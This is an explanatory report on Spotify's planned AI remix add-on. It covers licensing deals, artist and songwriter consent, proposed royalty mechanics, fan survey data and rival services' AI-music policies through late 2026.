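Tatiana Cirisano, an analyst at the market research firm MIDiA Research, expects people to enjoy making remixes more than listening to other people's. She told *On Point*, a programme from the radio station WBUR that WNYC republished, that this was a hunch, because MIDiA had not asked about it. Christopher Wares, who teaches music business at Berklee College of Music, also doubted that there was a huge market for the finished tracks. If they are right, remixes will crowd out very little. They will also earn artists little from plays, and will do little to help new listeners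 discover those artists, which is another benefit Spotify has promised. Spotify can't expect remixes to attract a large audience without taking some listening time from other music. (Whether they also take money depends on how Spotify pays for the plays, which it explained later in the year.)

Musicians who aren't famous have the most reason to worry. Fans will mostly remix songs they already know, so the tool is likely to favour songs that were "already winning" (Kołodziej, 2026, *Is Spotify Guarding Against One Type of AI Market Distortion*). Rajput feared that labels would have less reason to take risks on newer artists. But the rapper Saint Jhn's "Roses" had attracted little attention until a remix, made without AI, took it to number one in Britain in 2020. Cirisano compared a success on that scale to a winning lottery ticket.

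The claim that artists will have to join can't be tested yet. Damon Krukowski, a musician who works on AI and streaming for the labour group United Musicians and Allied Workers, thinks opting in won't be a real choice, because streaming brings in 84% of recorded music revenue in the United States and professionals cannot afford to leave it. But an artist who refuses to allow remixes can still have her songs on Spotify. Refusing would be expensive only if Spotify's recommendations favoured songs that fans can remix. Spotify could promise not to favour those songs and let an outside auditor check.

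### Control over a finished song

Kołodziej's main objection is about artistic choices rather than numbers. He calls a song "a pile of decisions". He argues that a singer may have kept the take on which her voice cracked because the perfect one meant nothing, and Spotify would let a customer replace that take. He doesn't object to an artist using AI to help write a song. He also accepts covers by people, such as Johnny Cash's version of "Hurt", because the performer brings something personal to the song and risks embarrassment.

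Others in the industry have similar concerns. PRS for Music, which collects royalties for British songwriters and publishers, said such tools must protect "the integrity of the work above all else", according to TechRadar's *Playing around with your favourite artist’s song is an ultimate expression*. Dan Mackta, managing director of the streaming service Qobuz, said his company was not considering anything similar because the music artists release is good enough.

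Spotify's best reply is that artists can keep their songs out of the tool, which gives them more control than a songwriter has over an ordinary cover. The original recording also stays unchanged. Some artists may even welcome remixes. Cirisano has spoken to musicians who would rather connect with fans this way than by making promotional videos of their daily routines.

An artist who agrees to take part may still want limits, like the vegetarian singer in the Universal-linked patent. Cirisano says artists have already said they would accept some kinds of changes to their lyrics but not others. She expects Spotify to start with a small catalogue and some restrictions.

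Kołodziej's objection is fairly weak where the singer and the songwriters have all made an informed choice, but much stronger where someone else has chosen for them, which musicians' organisations say is happening with AI licences.

On 22 June, 31 organisations published an open letter about those licences. The European Music Managers Alliance (EMMA) organised it, and the signatories listed in EMMA's *Artists And Songwriters Must Not Be Pressured Into AI Deals* include the Ivors Academy and the Musicians' Union in Britain, and Songwriters of North America. They said that major labels and publishers were writing to tell artists and songwriters that they would be opted in to AI uses by default, and that people signing new contracts were finding AI clauses among the standard terms. The organisations asked for specific consent to each use, a clear division of the money and an explanation of how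 artists could withdraw.

The letter does not name Spotify. Complete Music Update's *As majors sign more and more AI deals, creator organisations come together* (2026) includes the Spotify agreement among the deals that prompted it, along with those involving the AI companies Suno, Udio and Klay. It also reports that the major labels have promised to get artists' consent for voice clones and songwriters' consent for remixes. They have made no such general promise about training AI models. The complaint about default opt-ins therefore applies more clearly to training than to Spotify's tool. The letter doesn't list the companies that wrote to artists or give the number of artists contacted, so it is hard to judge how common the practice is.

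The IFPI, the record labels' international trade body, replied that labels had sued infringers and developed new licences to protect artists. That reply didn't answer the complaint, which was about how labels treat their own artists. Annabella Coldrick, who runs the Music Managers Forum in Britain, said managers were asking labels for the same courtesy labels demand from AI companies.

Naomi Pohl, general secretary of the Musicians' Union, was more positive in August about Spotify's agreement with the independent labels' agency Merlin, because it seemed to give artists a choice. She still worried that session musicians, who receive no share of streaming revenue, could be left out again. The American Federation of Musicians alleges in its lawsuit against Universal and Warner that its members got neither money nor credit when the labels licensed their recordings to Suno and Udio, according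 to AXS TV.

Krukowski's objection is almost the opposite of Kołodziej's. He opposes large companies setting the terms without musicians, then making money from something fans already do for free. He has no problem with fans altering his music, and didn't mind when they shared it on Napster, the file-sharing service of about 2000. His group has polled its members and takes no position on the technology. An opt-in rule lets Kołodziej keep his songs as he made them, but it does not give Krukowski the place he wants in the negotiations.

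### Whether fans will want it

MIDiA has the most relevant survey data. It questions 9,000 people every quarter, 1,000 in each of nine countries.

| Question | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Should fans be able to remix and create new versions of art and entertainment they love? | Americans aged 16 to 19 | 51% agreed |
| Are you interested in any of these ways to modify audio? | Americans aged 16 to 19 | 79% chose at least one |
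| Interest in some form of audio modification, early 2026 | All consumers | 54% |
| The same | Consumers aged 16 to 19 | 80% |

The wording here is a paraphrase, based on Cirisano's account and on comments by MIDiA's founder, Mark Mulligan, in TechRadar.

The high figures for interest include anyone who liked even one feature on a long list. The teenagers' favourites were changing a song's speed and using DJ-style tools to move between songs. Free software can do the first, and Spotify already offers the second. Someone could want both without being interested in AI covers. Cirisano and Mulligan also didn't describe any question about whether people would pay.

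The American teenage sample may be small too. If MIDiA's 1,000 American respondents matched the population, only 60 or 70 would be aged 16 to 19, and the margin of error on the 79% would be about ten points either way. But MIDiA may have surveyed extra teenagers for its report on that age group.

Krukowski dismissed the survey because Spotify and Universal are MIDiA's clients, and he called its questions leading. Cirisano replied that clients don't decide what MIDiA asks and that its researchers take care to avoid leading questions. She also said the vast majority of the same teenagers wanted the original creator to be paid. The survey is reasonable evidence that many young people like the idea of changing songs, but it doesn't measure how many will buy the add-on.

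MIDiA doesn't expect the product to become mainstream. It finds a large overlap between the keenest music fans and the people who want these features, perhaps because keen fans are more likely to sing or play an instrument. Kołodziej thinks a real superfan wants the record as the artist made it and seeks out the B-side. Both kinds of fan surely exist, and Spotify needs only some of them to pay. Wares hears the same split among his students, many of them musicians. Some would never use such a tool, while others are eager to try it.

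Attitudes to AI music in general are less clear. Lahiri (2026), in *Better than AI slop and piracy*, writes that more listeners seem not to care whether a track is AI-generated as long as they enjoy it, and points to AI songs that have topped charts. But the data company Luminate found that interest in AI music was falling among Gen Z and Gen Alpha, according to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026). The teenagers MIDiA finds keenest on altering songs belong to Gen Z, but both findings can be true, since a teenager could be bored by songs from invented singers and still want to hear a favourite singer try another style.

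None of this shows whether customers would tire of the tool. Norström told the Financial Times that Spotify wanted to avoid AI products that feel good in the moment but leave people thinking they have wasted their time. The remix tool could easily become such a product. The best evidence will be how many buyers are still paying and making remixes several months after launch.

### Fighting AI spam while selling AI remixes

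Spotify had been promising to protect musicians from AI for months before it announced the tool. In June 2025, Gustav Söderström said Spotify would welcome legal AI music by others but would not make its own. He did not think it was the company's job to make music in place of musicians, according to MusicRadar's *It's cheap content, right?*.

In September 2025, Spotify announced three measures:

- **Impersonation:** a track may imitate an artist's voice only if that artist has authorised it. Spotify also promised quicker action when someone uploads music to another artist's profile.
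- **Spam:** a new filter would look for mass uploads, duplicates, very short tracks and tricks to appear in searches. Spotify would stop recommending the tracks it caught.
- **Disclosure:** song credits would show whether AI had produced the vocals, the instruments or the post-production. Labels and distributors supply this information, and Spotify said it would not demote a track for including it.

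Universal welcomed the measures, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’*.

In April 2026, Spotify also introduced a badge for artists it had verified as human. Another new feature, Artist Profile Protection, lets musicians approve releases before they appear under their names. Spotify plans to offer it to all artists by the end of the year, according to McNeal (2026) in *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*.

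In August, Spotify announced an "AI Persona" badge for artist profiles that appear to show a realistic but invented person. An example from 2025 was the Velvet Sundown, a fake band that became popular with the help of AI-generated photographs (Carman, 2026, *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI*). The badges began to appear in mid-September. Spotify does not recommend music from AI Personas unless a listener has chosen to receive it, for example by following one. The badge describes who the artist appears to be, so a real person who makes every song with AI would not get one.

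Spotify first gave its best-known figure, 75 million deleted tracks, in September 2025. It referred to "spammy tracks" removed in the previous 12 months, and the company didn't say how many were AI-generated. The figure appeared again in July 2026, in TechCentral.ie's *Spotify removes 75m AI ‘slop’ tracks from its platform* (2026), and in October. By then Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*, was dating the deletions to "earlier this year", and the headline of Paul (2026), *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’*, linked all of them to slop or spam. These are probably the same deletions, so adding the figures together would probably count the same tracks more than once. The new figure in October was 50 million tracks that Spotify had stopped recommending over the past year.

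Selling AI remixes doesn't break these rules, which forbid deception and spam but allow AI voices when the artist has agreed. The tool fits less well with what Söderström said in 2025, because Spotify will now supply the generator. He could answer that he was talking about music Spotify would make itself instead of paying musicians, whereas fans will make these tracks and artists will be paid.

Kołodziej's objection is harder to answer. He accepts that Spotify is right to fight fake listeners, who draw money and attention away from artists, but argues that real listeners playing synthetic versions of famous songs could also distort the market. Spotify's own case for its spam filter supports him, since the company said in 2025 that spam could dilute royalties and affect the attention that honest artists receive. Ten thousand versions of one song could do the same to a musician unconnected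 with it, even if the song's singer has agreed to the versions and is earning money from them.

Spotify could reduce the problem by treating remixes like AI Personas, which it leaves out of recommendations unless a listener asks for them. The persona rule doesn't cover remixes because the singer is real. Extending it would protect other musicians but make remixes less useful for finding new listeners.

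Two rivals are stricter about AI music. Deezer labels wholly AI-generated tracks and recommends none of them. Tidal used to label them and pay no royalties, but on 24 November it announced that from 9 December it would reject and remove them. It will also forbid distributors to deliver them. Tidal plans to delete about 27 million tracks, according to *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music* (Resnikoff, 2026), or 29 million, according to *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks* (Houghton, 2026). Tidal has separately taken down more than 65,000 tracks that it suspected of using artists' names without permission.

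Tidal will still accept music that people make with some help from AI, so it will have to decide how much to allow. Spotify's Sam Duboff, who works on artist policy, said in July that the line between AI music and other music was becoming less clear. Tidal's rule would seem to allow a dance remix that keeps the singer's original vocal, because the remix is not wholly AI-generated. But it might bar a cover with an AI singer and AI instruments, even if the artist and every songwriter had agreed to it.

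## August to November 2026: more licences and a plan for paying artists

By the time Tidal announced its ban in late November, Spotify had found three more licensors for its remix tool, but Sony and Warner had not signed. During the autumn, Spotify executives and unnamed sources began to explain how artists would earn money when people play a fan's remix.

| Licensor | Date (2026) | What it licenses | Who has to agree |
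|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 21 May | Recordings and songs | Artists and songwriters |
| Merlin | 4 August | Independent labels' recordings | The label, then the artist |
| Kobalt | 13 August | Songs | Songwriters, by a process not yet public |
| Believe and TuneCore | 20 October | Music they distribute for artists and labels | The artist or label, in two steps |

### Merlin and the independent labels

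Merlin's members, which include the independent labels Domino, Sub Pop, Warp and Ninja Tune, together hold 15% of the global recorded music market, according to Spotify. The agreement lets artists on labels that use Merlin's Spotify deal decide whether to take part. It does not itself put any of the members' music into the tool.

Gustav Söderström told investors the same day that artists would choose which of their songs to open for remixing. A singer could apparently offer her old hits but withhold a song about her father's death, which partly answers a question left open in May. He did not say whether artists could also choose which kinds of remix to allow.

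Spotify's executives stressed that Merlin's network has 30,000 labels. Artists on those labels may get an invitation, but the figure doesn't show how many will accept. The 15% is also an upper limit, because some large Merlin members license their music to Spotify directly, as Music Business Worldwide's *The Empire Strikes Back* explains. Those members would presumably need their own agreements for the tool.

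Merlin's members license recordings, so Spotify still needs separate permission to use the songs themselves. That permission may be easier to get for independent music than for chart pop. A singer who writes alone and has no publisher can approve the use of both the recording and the song herself.

### Kobalt and songs with several publishers

Kobalt, the largest independent music publisher, looks after more than a million songs. It sold its recorded music business, AWAL, to Sony in 2021. The new agreement therefore concerns songwriters, not recording artists, as PPC Land's *Kobalt songwriters gain paid Spotify remix income in publishing side deal* (2026) points out. Music Business Worldwide's *After Universal and Merlin deals, Spotify inks agreement with Kobalt* (2026) reports that Kobalt was the first publisher outside Universal to license the tool.

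The deal came exactly a year after the two companies signed a direct American licence, which Kobalt (2025) described as a framework for new formats. Universal had also signed a direct licence before making its deal.

In Spotify's announcement, Kobalt's chief executive, Laurent Hubert, said Spotify's tools rested on "ethical training, fair compensation, and intentional guardrails". The May statement had not mentioned training. Hubert's phrase suggests that Kobalt received some assurance about the music used to train the model, but he did not define "ethical", and the word could mean anything from a fully licensed training set to a promise about future versions.

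Songs with several publishers are harder to license. Suppose an artist on a Merlin label records a song by three writers. Kobalt controls 50% of the song, Universal 30% and Sony's publishing arm 20%. The label and the artist have agreed to remixes, and Spotify has licences from the publishers of 80% of the song. But a remix uses the whole song, so Spotify would also need a licence from Sony's publishing arm. If it keeps its promise to songwriters, it would need the consent of all three writers too.

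If Universal also controlled Sony's 20%, Spotify's existing licences might be enough, depending on whether Spotify can add the two publishers' shares together. Kobalt's agreement with ElevenLabs is stricter. It covers a song only if Kobalt controls 100% of the mechanical rights, the rights to reproduce it. A song by one Kobalt writer and one Universal writer would be excluded even if both writers wanted it included. According to Music Business Worldwide, Spotify and Kobalt did not explain how their own agreement treats songs shared between publishers.

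Even if every publisher joins, songs by large teams will be the hardest to clear. If each writer had an 80% chance of agreeing and decided independently, Spotify could expect to clear 80% of songs with one writer but only 33% of songs with five (0.8^5). Co-writers talk to each other and often share a manager, so the actual drop should be smaller. But many recent hits have several writers, and a writer with just a 5% share may be able to keep a song out.

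### Believe and TuneCore

The Merlin agreement did not cover Believe, because Believe licenses music directly to Spotify. It does this for itself and for TuneCore, its service for musicians who release their own work.

Believe's artists have to agree twice, according to Hypebot's *Believe, TuneCore Artists Can Opt Into Spotify’s AI Remix Tool* (2026). Believe first asks whether they want to be considered for AI programmes in general, then sends those who say yes details of Spotify's tool so they can decide about it separately. Artists who ignore the emails stay out, unlike the artists in the June open letter whose labels had reportedly opted them in by default. But an artist who dislikes AI song generators may refuse at the first step and never hear about a remix tool she might have accepted.

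The agreement allows remixes and covers of existing songs but not wholly new works, and each fan-made track will link back to the original. Believe's chief executive, Denis Ladegaillerie, said it would encourage fans to make remixes inside Spotify's "controlled platform" (a translation from the German), as Schwarzkopp reported in *Believe klinkt sich bei KI-Remixen von Spotify ein* (2026). This also suggests that the tracks will stay in the app. Believe does not require that of every service it licenses, since it has also licensed Suno, whose users can download their songs.

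Hypebot noted that the companies had not disclosed the royalty rates or the revenue split. Artists at TuneCore may therefore have to decide without knowing how much they will earn from a remix, unless Believe tells them privately at the second step.

### Launching without every major label

On the earnings call of 4 August, the analyst Jason Bazinet asked whether Spotify needed agreements with all the major labels before launching. "We do not need a deal with all the majors," Söderström replied. He wanted as many artists as possible but did not expect to get everyone. He said Spotify had started without large parts of the catalogue, and that acts such as the Beatles and Metallica took many years to join (Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify says it doesn’t need deals with all the majors* (2026)).

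The comparison is only partly fair. People did subscribe to Spotify without the Beatles, but the band's absence didn't keep other artists' music off the service. The absence of Sony and Warner does affect other companies' artists, because both own large publishers. A Universal singer who recorded a song partly written by a Sony songwriter may be unable to offer it for remixing.

Sony and Warner were still negotiating with Spotify at the end of October, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Music Business Worldwide. Neither appears to object to the idea, since both supported Spotify's October 2025 pledge. Warner has licensed Udio and Suno, which suggests that its disagreement with Spotify is about terms. Sony has licensed neither and is suing both, so it may take longer than Warner to reach a deal, although those lawsuits are about training on its music without permission.

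The tool's four licensors at the end of October also did not include three large independent companies that license their music to Spotify outside Merlin: the distributor DistroKid, the label and distributor Empire, and BMG.

Söderström said the next step would be a "research preview" for some users, which could start with a small catalogue. An artist's fans would remix that artist's songs and tell Spotify which versions they preferred. Spotify would use those choices for reinforcement learning, a training method that makes a model more likely to produce the kind of output people rated highly. For example, a fan who asks for a house version of a folk song might receive two and choose the one with the clearer vocal. After many thousands of similar choices, the model should produce clear vocals more often.

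He called this a way to make the product good rather than a test of it, according to StatementDog's transcript, *Spotify Technology S.A. (SPOT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). In February he had said that the technology was ready and only the rights were missing, but in August he told investors there was "more work to do before launch".

Söderström also thought that Spotify's 777 million users gave it a unique advantage in this training. But only users who make remixes and compare them produce the data, and they are a much smaller group. Suno and Udio already have users who make songs every day and can collect preferences in the same way. Spotify's advantage may instead be that its users will remix songs they know well, so they can tell when a version has lost what they liked about the original.

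An artist who lets fans remix her songs in the preview may not realise that the fans' ratings will improve a model that other people use on other artists' music. Spotify has not said whether opting in includes consent to this.

### Three accounts of the payment plan

In February, Complete Music Update had asked which pool would fund payments for plays of AI derivatives. Söderström gave the first public hint on 9 September, at a Goldman Sachs conference. He said that a fan's remix "increases the share of the streaming pool that you [the artist] get", which implied that remixes would draw on the same pool as all other music.

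On 30 October, the Financial Times reported that Spotify had proposed to pay the royalties from fans' remixes to the artists behind the original songs, citing people familiar with the plans. Its sources said Spotify was also building a way to include remixes in playlists and credit their plays to the original tracks on its charts. Spotify declined to comment, so both details are unconfirmed.

In November, Christian Luiga, the finance chief, confirmed at a Morgan Stanley conference that Spotify would pay for remix streams from the pool, as it does for any other song. He said it would also charge for the feature in a way that preserved the margin "for us and for them", as Schwarzkopp reported in *Spotify-CFO deutet Problem bei KI-Remix-Tool an* (2026). (The quotation is translated back from German, and "them" presumably means the rights holders.) He also said that the tool still needed more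 artists.

Luiga also said that people on the free tier will be able to play remixes without buying the add-on. Their plays will earn money from the ordinary pool, like their other listening.

An artist could therefore earn from remixes in two ways, through plays and through the add-on fee. The fee could matter more, but nobody has explained how Spotify will divide it. Suppose a fan pays $4.50 for a month, makes 50 versions of one song and plays each one twice. At a third of a cent per play, those 100 plays are worth 33 cents. If most people enjoy making remixes more than listening to other people's, as Tatiana Cirisano of MIDiA expects, most of the money will come from the fee. Spotify could divide it according to how many remixes fans make, how often the remixes are played or in some other way, and each method would favour different artists.

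Söderström presented the plan as a new source of income for older acts. He said artists from the 1980s and 1990s could previously only hope that another artist would remix or cover one of their songs. He may have understated the benefit. The original singer earns nothing from an ordinary cover unless she wrote the song, but if the Financial Times is right, she would be paid for an AI cover either way.

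It is less clear who earns what when a fan swaps a song's original voice for another singer's, one of the newspaper's examples. The first singer is the artist behind the original, but people are probably listening for the second singer's voice. The system described in the Universal-linked patent would pay both singers. Spotify has not said whether it will. Söderström's assurance in August that Spotify's remixes would have "real artists with real voices" also fits this case badly, since the second singer never performed the song.

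Songwriters have their own reason to want the details. Publishing usually gets about 25% of streaming royalties and recordings about 75%, according to Music Business Worldwide. In June, the American publishers' trade association announced an agreement with Udio that its president, David Israelite, called the first to value songs and recordings equally. Publishers could ask Spotify for a better split too, especially for covers that keep the tune and words but none of the original recording. Charlie Hellman said in the Kobalt announcement that "covers and remixes begin with the song", which lends some support to that argument.

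### Remixes on the charts

Crediting plays to the original would combine many small audiences. Suppose one song has 1,000,000 plays in a week and a rival has 1,100,000. Fans make 10,000 remixes of the first song, and each gets 20 plays. No single remix would come close to charting, but together they would add 200,000 plays and move the song ahead of its rival.

This benefits artists because a popular remix could not push the original off the chart. It also gives them a reason beyond royalties to take part, since a high chart position attracts attention.

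The same rule puts artists who refuse at a disadvantage. If remix plays count on the charts, these artists have to compete with songs that can collect plays from thousands of versions, even if Spotify doesn't change its recommendations. That would strengthen Damon Krukowski's claim that musicians will have little real choice about opting in, which seemed weak as long as Spotify treated artists who opted in and those who refused equally. The reported plan applies only to Spotify's own charts, and companies such as Billboard set their own rules.

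### Who gains and who loses from a shared pool

The effect of Luiga's plan depends on what people would have played instead of the remixes. The following example leaves out the add-on fee for now. If the pool for a month is $1,000,000 and listeners play 100 million tracks, each play is worth one cent. An artist with 1 million plays receives $10,000, and all the others share $990,000. The artist then joins the remix tool, and fans' versions of her songs get 200,000 plays.

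| What the 200,000 remix plays replace | The artist receives | Everyone else receives | Change for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because people listen more | $11,976 | $988,024 | −$1,976 |
| Plays of her own originals | $10,000 | $990,000 | None |
| Plays of other artists | $12,000 | $988,000 | −$2,000 |

If the remixes add to total listening, she has 1.2 million of the 100.2 million plays and receives $11,976 of the $1,000,000. The other artists have as many plays as before but together receive $1,976 less because of dilution.

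If fans play remixes in place of an artist's originals, the total number of plays stays the same, and so does everyone's payment from the pool. Only her share of the add-on fee would then make it worthwhile for her to let people alter her songs.

If the remixes replace other artists' songs, she gains $2,000 and the others lose $2,000. The total loss is almost the same as with extra listening, but it is divided differently. Extra listening costs each artist with a million plays about $20, while under replacement the loss falls on the artists whose songs fans stopped playing. A musician who lost 50,000 plays would be $500 worse off.

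No one knows how many remix plays would be extra and how many would replace plays of her originals or of other artists' songs. If half were extra and the rest came equally from her originals and from other artists, she would receive about $11,489. Remixes add no money to the pool, so anything she gains from it comes from other artists. Those artists may include some who refused to join, and some who wanted to join but shared a song with a writer whose publisher was unlicensed.

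The amounts are small because 200,000 plays are 0.2% of the total. If remixes of many artists' songs added 5 million plays, a musician with a million plays whose songs aren't in the tool would receive $9,524, which is $476 less than without the remixes.

Spotify could have paid for remix plays entirely from the add-on fee. In the example, extra listening would then cost the other artists nothing. Even if remixes replaced 200,000 plays of their tracks, they would lose only about $20 between them, because fewer plays would share the same pool. The artist who took part would bear the risk instead. If fans played remixes in place of her originals, her income from the ordinary pool would fall to $8,016, and she would need at least $1,984 from the fee to break even.

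Spotify is trying to persuade artists to join, so it understandably chose a shared pool, which protects those who do. A separate pool would protect everybody else, but Spotify could also do that by putting some of the fee into the shared pool. If listening increases, another $2,000 would restore the rate of one cent per play. If two-thirds of a $4.50 fee went into the pool, 667 customers would cover that amount. Luiga did not say whether any of the fee would go there.

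### How much new money

The fee income can only be guessed. Spotify had 306 million subscribers by October, according to *Spotify Hits 306 Million Premium Subscribers as Revenue Grows 16%* (Cobb, 2026). If 1% of them bought the add-on at $4.50 a month, the middle of the reported price range, they would pay about $165 million a year.

Spotify paid out over $11 billion for music in 2025. That figure is not directly comparable with the $162 million, which is what customers would pay before Spotify takes its share. Spotify's gross margin was 33.4% in the second quarter of 2026. If it also kept about a third of the add-on fee and paid the rest to rights holders, they would get about $108 million, or roughly 1% of the 2025 total.

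Even this estimate may be too high. Audiobooks+, Spotify's most successful add-on, had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue by August, and the remix tool would have to earn over 50% more than Audiobooks+ to meet the estimate. Spotify also charges less in poorer countries, where many of its subscribers live. And each remix costs money to generate. Alex Norström told investors in August that AI products have a cost for every use, and the credits that Spotify sells for some of them buy a limited amount of computing. Spotify may have to limit remixes too, or accept a lower margin on its heaviest users.

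For the industry, $108 million a year is a small sum, but it could matter to the artists who take part. Split among 5,000 acts, it would average $21,600 each, before labels, publishers and co-writers took their shares. The most popular acts would get most of it. With only 500 acts, the average would be $216,000, but far fewer people would pay for a tool with so little to remix. Söderström said the tool would take time to become a material source of revenue.

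Growth in Spotify's total payments is little comfort to musicians outside the tool. In *Louder & Clearer 2026*, the newsletter writer Hunter (2026) calculated that the company's payout grew by $1 billion in 2025 while the average amount per artist fell by at least $217.

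## October to December 2026: the price, the launch date and the artists' consent

In the autumn of 2026, artists deciding whether to join did not know the tool's price or launch date. On 30 October, the Financial Times reported that Spotify planned to launch it in the first quarter of 2027, might unveil it around the Grammy Awards on 7 February, and was considering charging $4 to $5 a month. The launch date came from people familiar with the plans, but only one of them gave the price. They warned that neither was final, according to Music Business Worldwide.

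Other outlets repeated these figures within days, but they were summarising the same article, so they don't independently confirm the figures. Spotify declined to comment to the Financial Times. It also did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to Reuters' *Spotify Targets 2027 Launch For AI Remix Service* (2026). Spotify's own announcements give no price or date, as EconoTimes' *Spotify Weighs a $4-to-$5 Monthly Fee for AI Remix Tool, FT Reports* (2026) points out.

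### How firm the plan is

The remix add-on would raise an individual American subscriber's bill from $12.99 to between $16.99 and $17.99, an increase of 31% to 38%. The add-on would cost nearly as much as "Music Pro", the broader package that Spotify was considering in early 2025. Its value to a customer will depend largely on how many of their favourite songs it includes.

Spotify had held its third-quarter earnings call on 22 October, eight days before the newspaper's report. EconoTimes' *Spotify Aims to Handle Music Requests Routed Through AI Assistants* (2026) reports that Gustav Söderström talked about people requesting music through AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, but does not mention the remix tool. KSL's *Spotify forecasts fourth-quarter profit above estimates on AI bets* reports that the company forecast a fourth-quarter profit above Wall Street's estimates and was counting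 on its AI features to attract users over the holidays. If the reported launch date is right, the remix tool will arrive too late to help attract holiday users.

Spotify does not appear to have opened the research preview that Söderström promised in August. On 5 December, the Grammys were about nine weeks away, which left little time to let some fans try the tool, improve the model with their choices and start selling it. Spotify could instead announce the tool or open the preview at the Grammys, and start charging in March.

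Christian Luiga made the launch date look less certain in November. Asked at the Morgan Stanley conference what still had to happen before the launch, he named no date and said there was no hurry because Spotify wanted a model that would last for many years, Schwarzkopp reported. He also said Spotify believed its product was ready, whereas Söderström had said in August that it still needed work. If both were right, Spotify finished the software in the autumn and is now waiting for artists.

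### Why a label's licence is not enough

In August, Söderström said that "virtually every rights holder who wants can join in" and called independent companies' enthusiasm "striking", according to Music Business Worldwide. But rights holders are often companies, and a company's licence only allows Spotify to ask its artists to take part. Luiga said that the acts themselves had to opt in, even where Spotify had an agreement with Universal, Believe or Kobalt.

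Luiga's remark should settle the confusion in May over whether artists would have to opt in or opt out. It is a better guide than some of the coverage, which still used looser language. TechSpot's *Spotify plans to let users remix artists' songs using AI next year* (2026), for example, described a right to "veto" the use of one's music, which could suggest that songs are included until somebody objects.

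Complete Music Update's *Spotify’s transformation into an AI slop factory commences* had predicted that licensing would probably be harder than building the technology, especially for songs, which often have several owners. Collecting societies also control some of the rights, particularly for music from outside Britain and America.

Suppose a singer called Ruth records a ballad for a Universal label. She wrote it with Colin and Helga. Universal publishes Ruth's share, Kobalt publishes Colin's and Sony publishes Helga's. A fan wants to keep the original band but replace Ruth's voice with that of Frank, a singer signed to Warner. (All four people are invented.)

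| Who | What is known of Spotify's rules | What American law would require |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, as the singer | She has to opt in | Her consent only if her contract gives her a say |
| Universal's label | It signed in May | A licence, because the new track contains its recording |
| Ruth, Colin and Helga, as songwriters | Spotify promises to use "participating" songwriters, but has not said whether all three must agree | Their consent only if they kept the rights or their contracts give them a say |
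| The three publishers | Universal and Kobalt have signed; Sony was still negotiating in late October | A licence for the song |
| Frank | Artists decide for themselves, but Spotify has published no separate rule for voices | His permission in most states, under the right of publicity |
| Warner, Frank's label | It was still negotiating in late October | No recording licence if the new vocal contains none of its sounds, but Frank's contract may give it a say |

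If Spotify needs permission from everyone in the table, the fan's request depends on four people and five businesses, counting Universal's label and publisher separately. A dance version that keeps Ruth's own voice would not need permission from Frank or Warner, which leaves three people and four businesses.

The law on shared songs is less strict than the table suggests. In the United States, one co-owner can usually license a whole song without asking the others, if the licence is not exclusive and the co-owner shares the proceeds. But publishers normally license only their own shares, and in Britain every co-owner has to agree. In practice, Spotify therefore needs Sony's agreement. Spotify may also have to deal with GEMA if Helga is German.

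Ruth may have little legal protection. If her contract lets Universal license remixes without asking her, copyright law would not stop Universal from putting her recording in the tool. The right of publicity would not help her much either, because this version removes her voice. She would then depend on the opt-in rule, which is a promise by the companies. They may have written it into their contract with each other, but outsiders can't check. Established stars often negotiate a right to approve remixes, so Universal may have to ask them regardless of Spotify's policy.

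Frank has a stronger legal position in most states, even though the track uses none of his recordings. To include him without asking, a label would have to show that his contract covered a synthetic version of his voice, and few older contracts would have provided for that.

Spotify has still not said which kinds of remix an artist can refuse. A singer might let fans replace her voice with anyone's except her former husband's. Spotify could hardly ask artists about each combination, since 1,000 singers would produce 999,000 pairings of one singer's song with another's voice. It would need general settings, and an artist who dislikes them may prefer to stay out altogether.

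### How much of the music would be missing

Each extra permission required leaves fewer songs in the tool. Suppose a customer has 100 favourite songs, half come from labels with licences, and a third of those labels' artists opt in. That leaves about 17 songs. If the writers and publishers approve 60% of these, the customer can remix about ten of her favourites.

Voice swaps would fail more often, because the second singer must also have agreed. On the same assumptions, about one in six of the singers she likes and one in ten of her favourite songs would be available, so a request combining a random favourite song with a random favourite singer would succeed about once in 60 attempts.

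If the share of artists who opt in doubled to two-thirds, the number of songs would double to 20, but the chance of a successful voice swap would quadruple, to about one in 15. These percentages are invented, and real customers will probably choose from a menu of available songs instead of typing requests at random. But the example shows why a tool with few artists could disappoint people even if the software worked perfectly, and why Spotify gains more from each new artist as participation grows.

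Luiga did not say how many artists would be enough. The number alone would be a poor measure, because most customers would find 20 famous singers more useful than 10,000 unknown ones. A better measure would be the share of Premium subscribers' listening that comes from songs open to remixing. Spotify has the data to calculate this for every country and age group.

### Who has agreed so far

No well-known artist appears to have publicly joined or refused. The Financial Times reported that Spotify and Universal had been meeting artists individually to persuade them, and one of its sources said that today's major stars had been harder to sign than some veteran acts. According to TechSpot, the newspaper reported that several unnamed stars were "pushing back". Music Business Worldwide more cautiously describes current stars as "harder to sign up", which could mean that they object to the idea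 or that their lawyers want more money.

Olivia Rodrigo, who is signed to Universal, came closest to a public refusal. "I would never use AI in any of my music," she told The Hollywood Reporter in October, calling this a "hard line". She was talking about how she makes her own records, not about Spotify's tool. She could keep to that line and still let fans use AI to change her finished songs, but an artist who feels this strongly seems unlikely to be among the first to allow it.

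Luiga's remarks are the best evidence that too few artists have agreed to take part, because he was speaking publicly and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. He said that launching with too few acts would mean releasing a poor product. Universal was working to persuade its artists, but the idea was new to them, and artists "think differently from finance people" (translated back from the German). He would not say how many had agreed, because he thought the labels should answer that.

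Universal has an incentive to publish the number of artists who have joined if it is impressive. Its silence suggests that it isn't, although the company may be waiting until the launch to announce it. The decision is also harder for an artist because her manager has to advise her without knowing whether she would join 20 others or 2,000.

Universal has a financial interest in how it advises artists, because it will earn money from the add-on. It also decides how much to spend on promoting each artist's next album, so a singer might agree to the tool to stay on good terms with her label. The managers' groups warned about this sort of pressure in their June letter. There is no public evidence that Universal has threatened anyone or offered better promotion in return for consent.

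### An older act, a current star and an unknown

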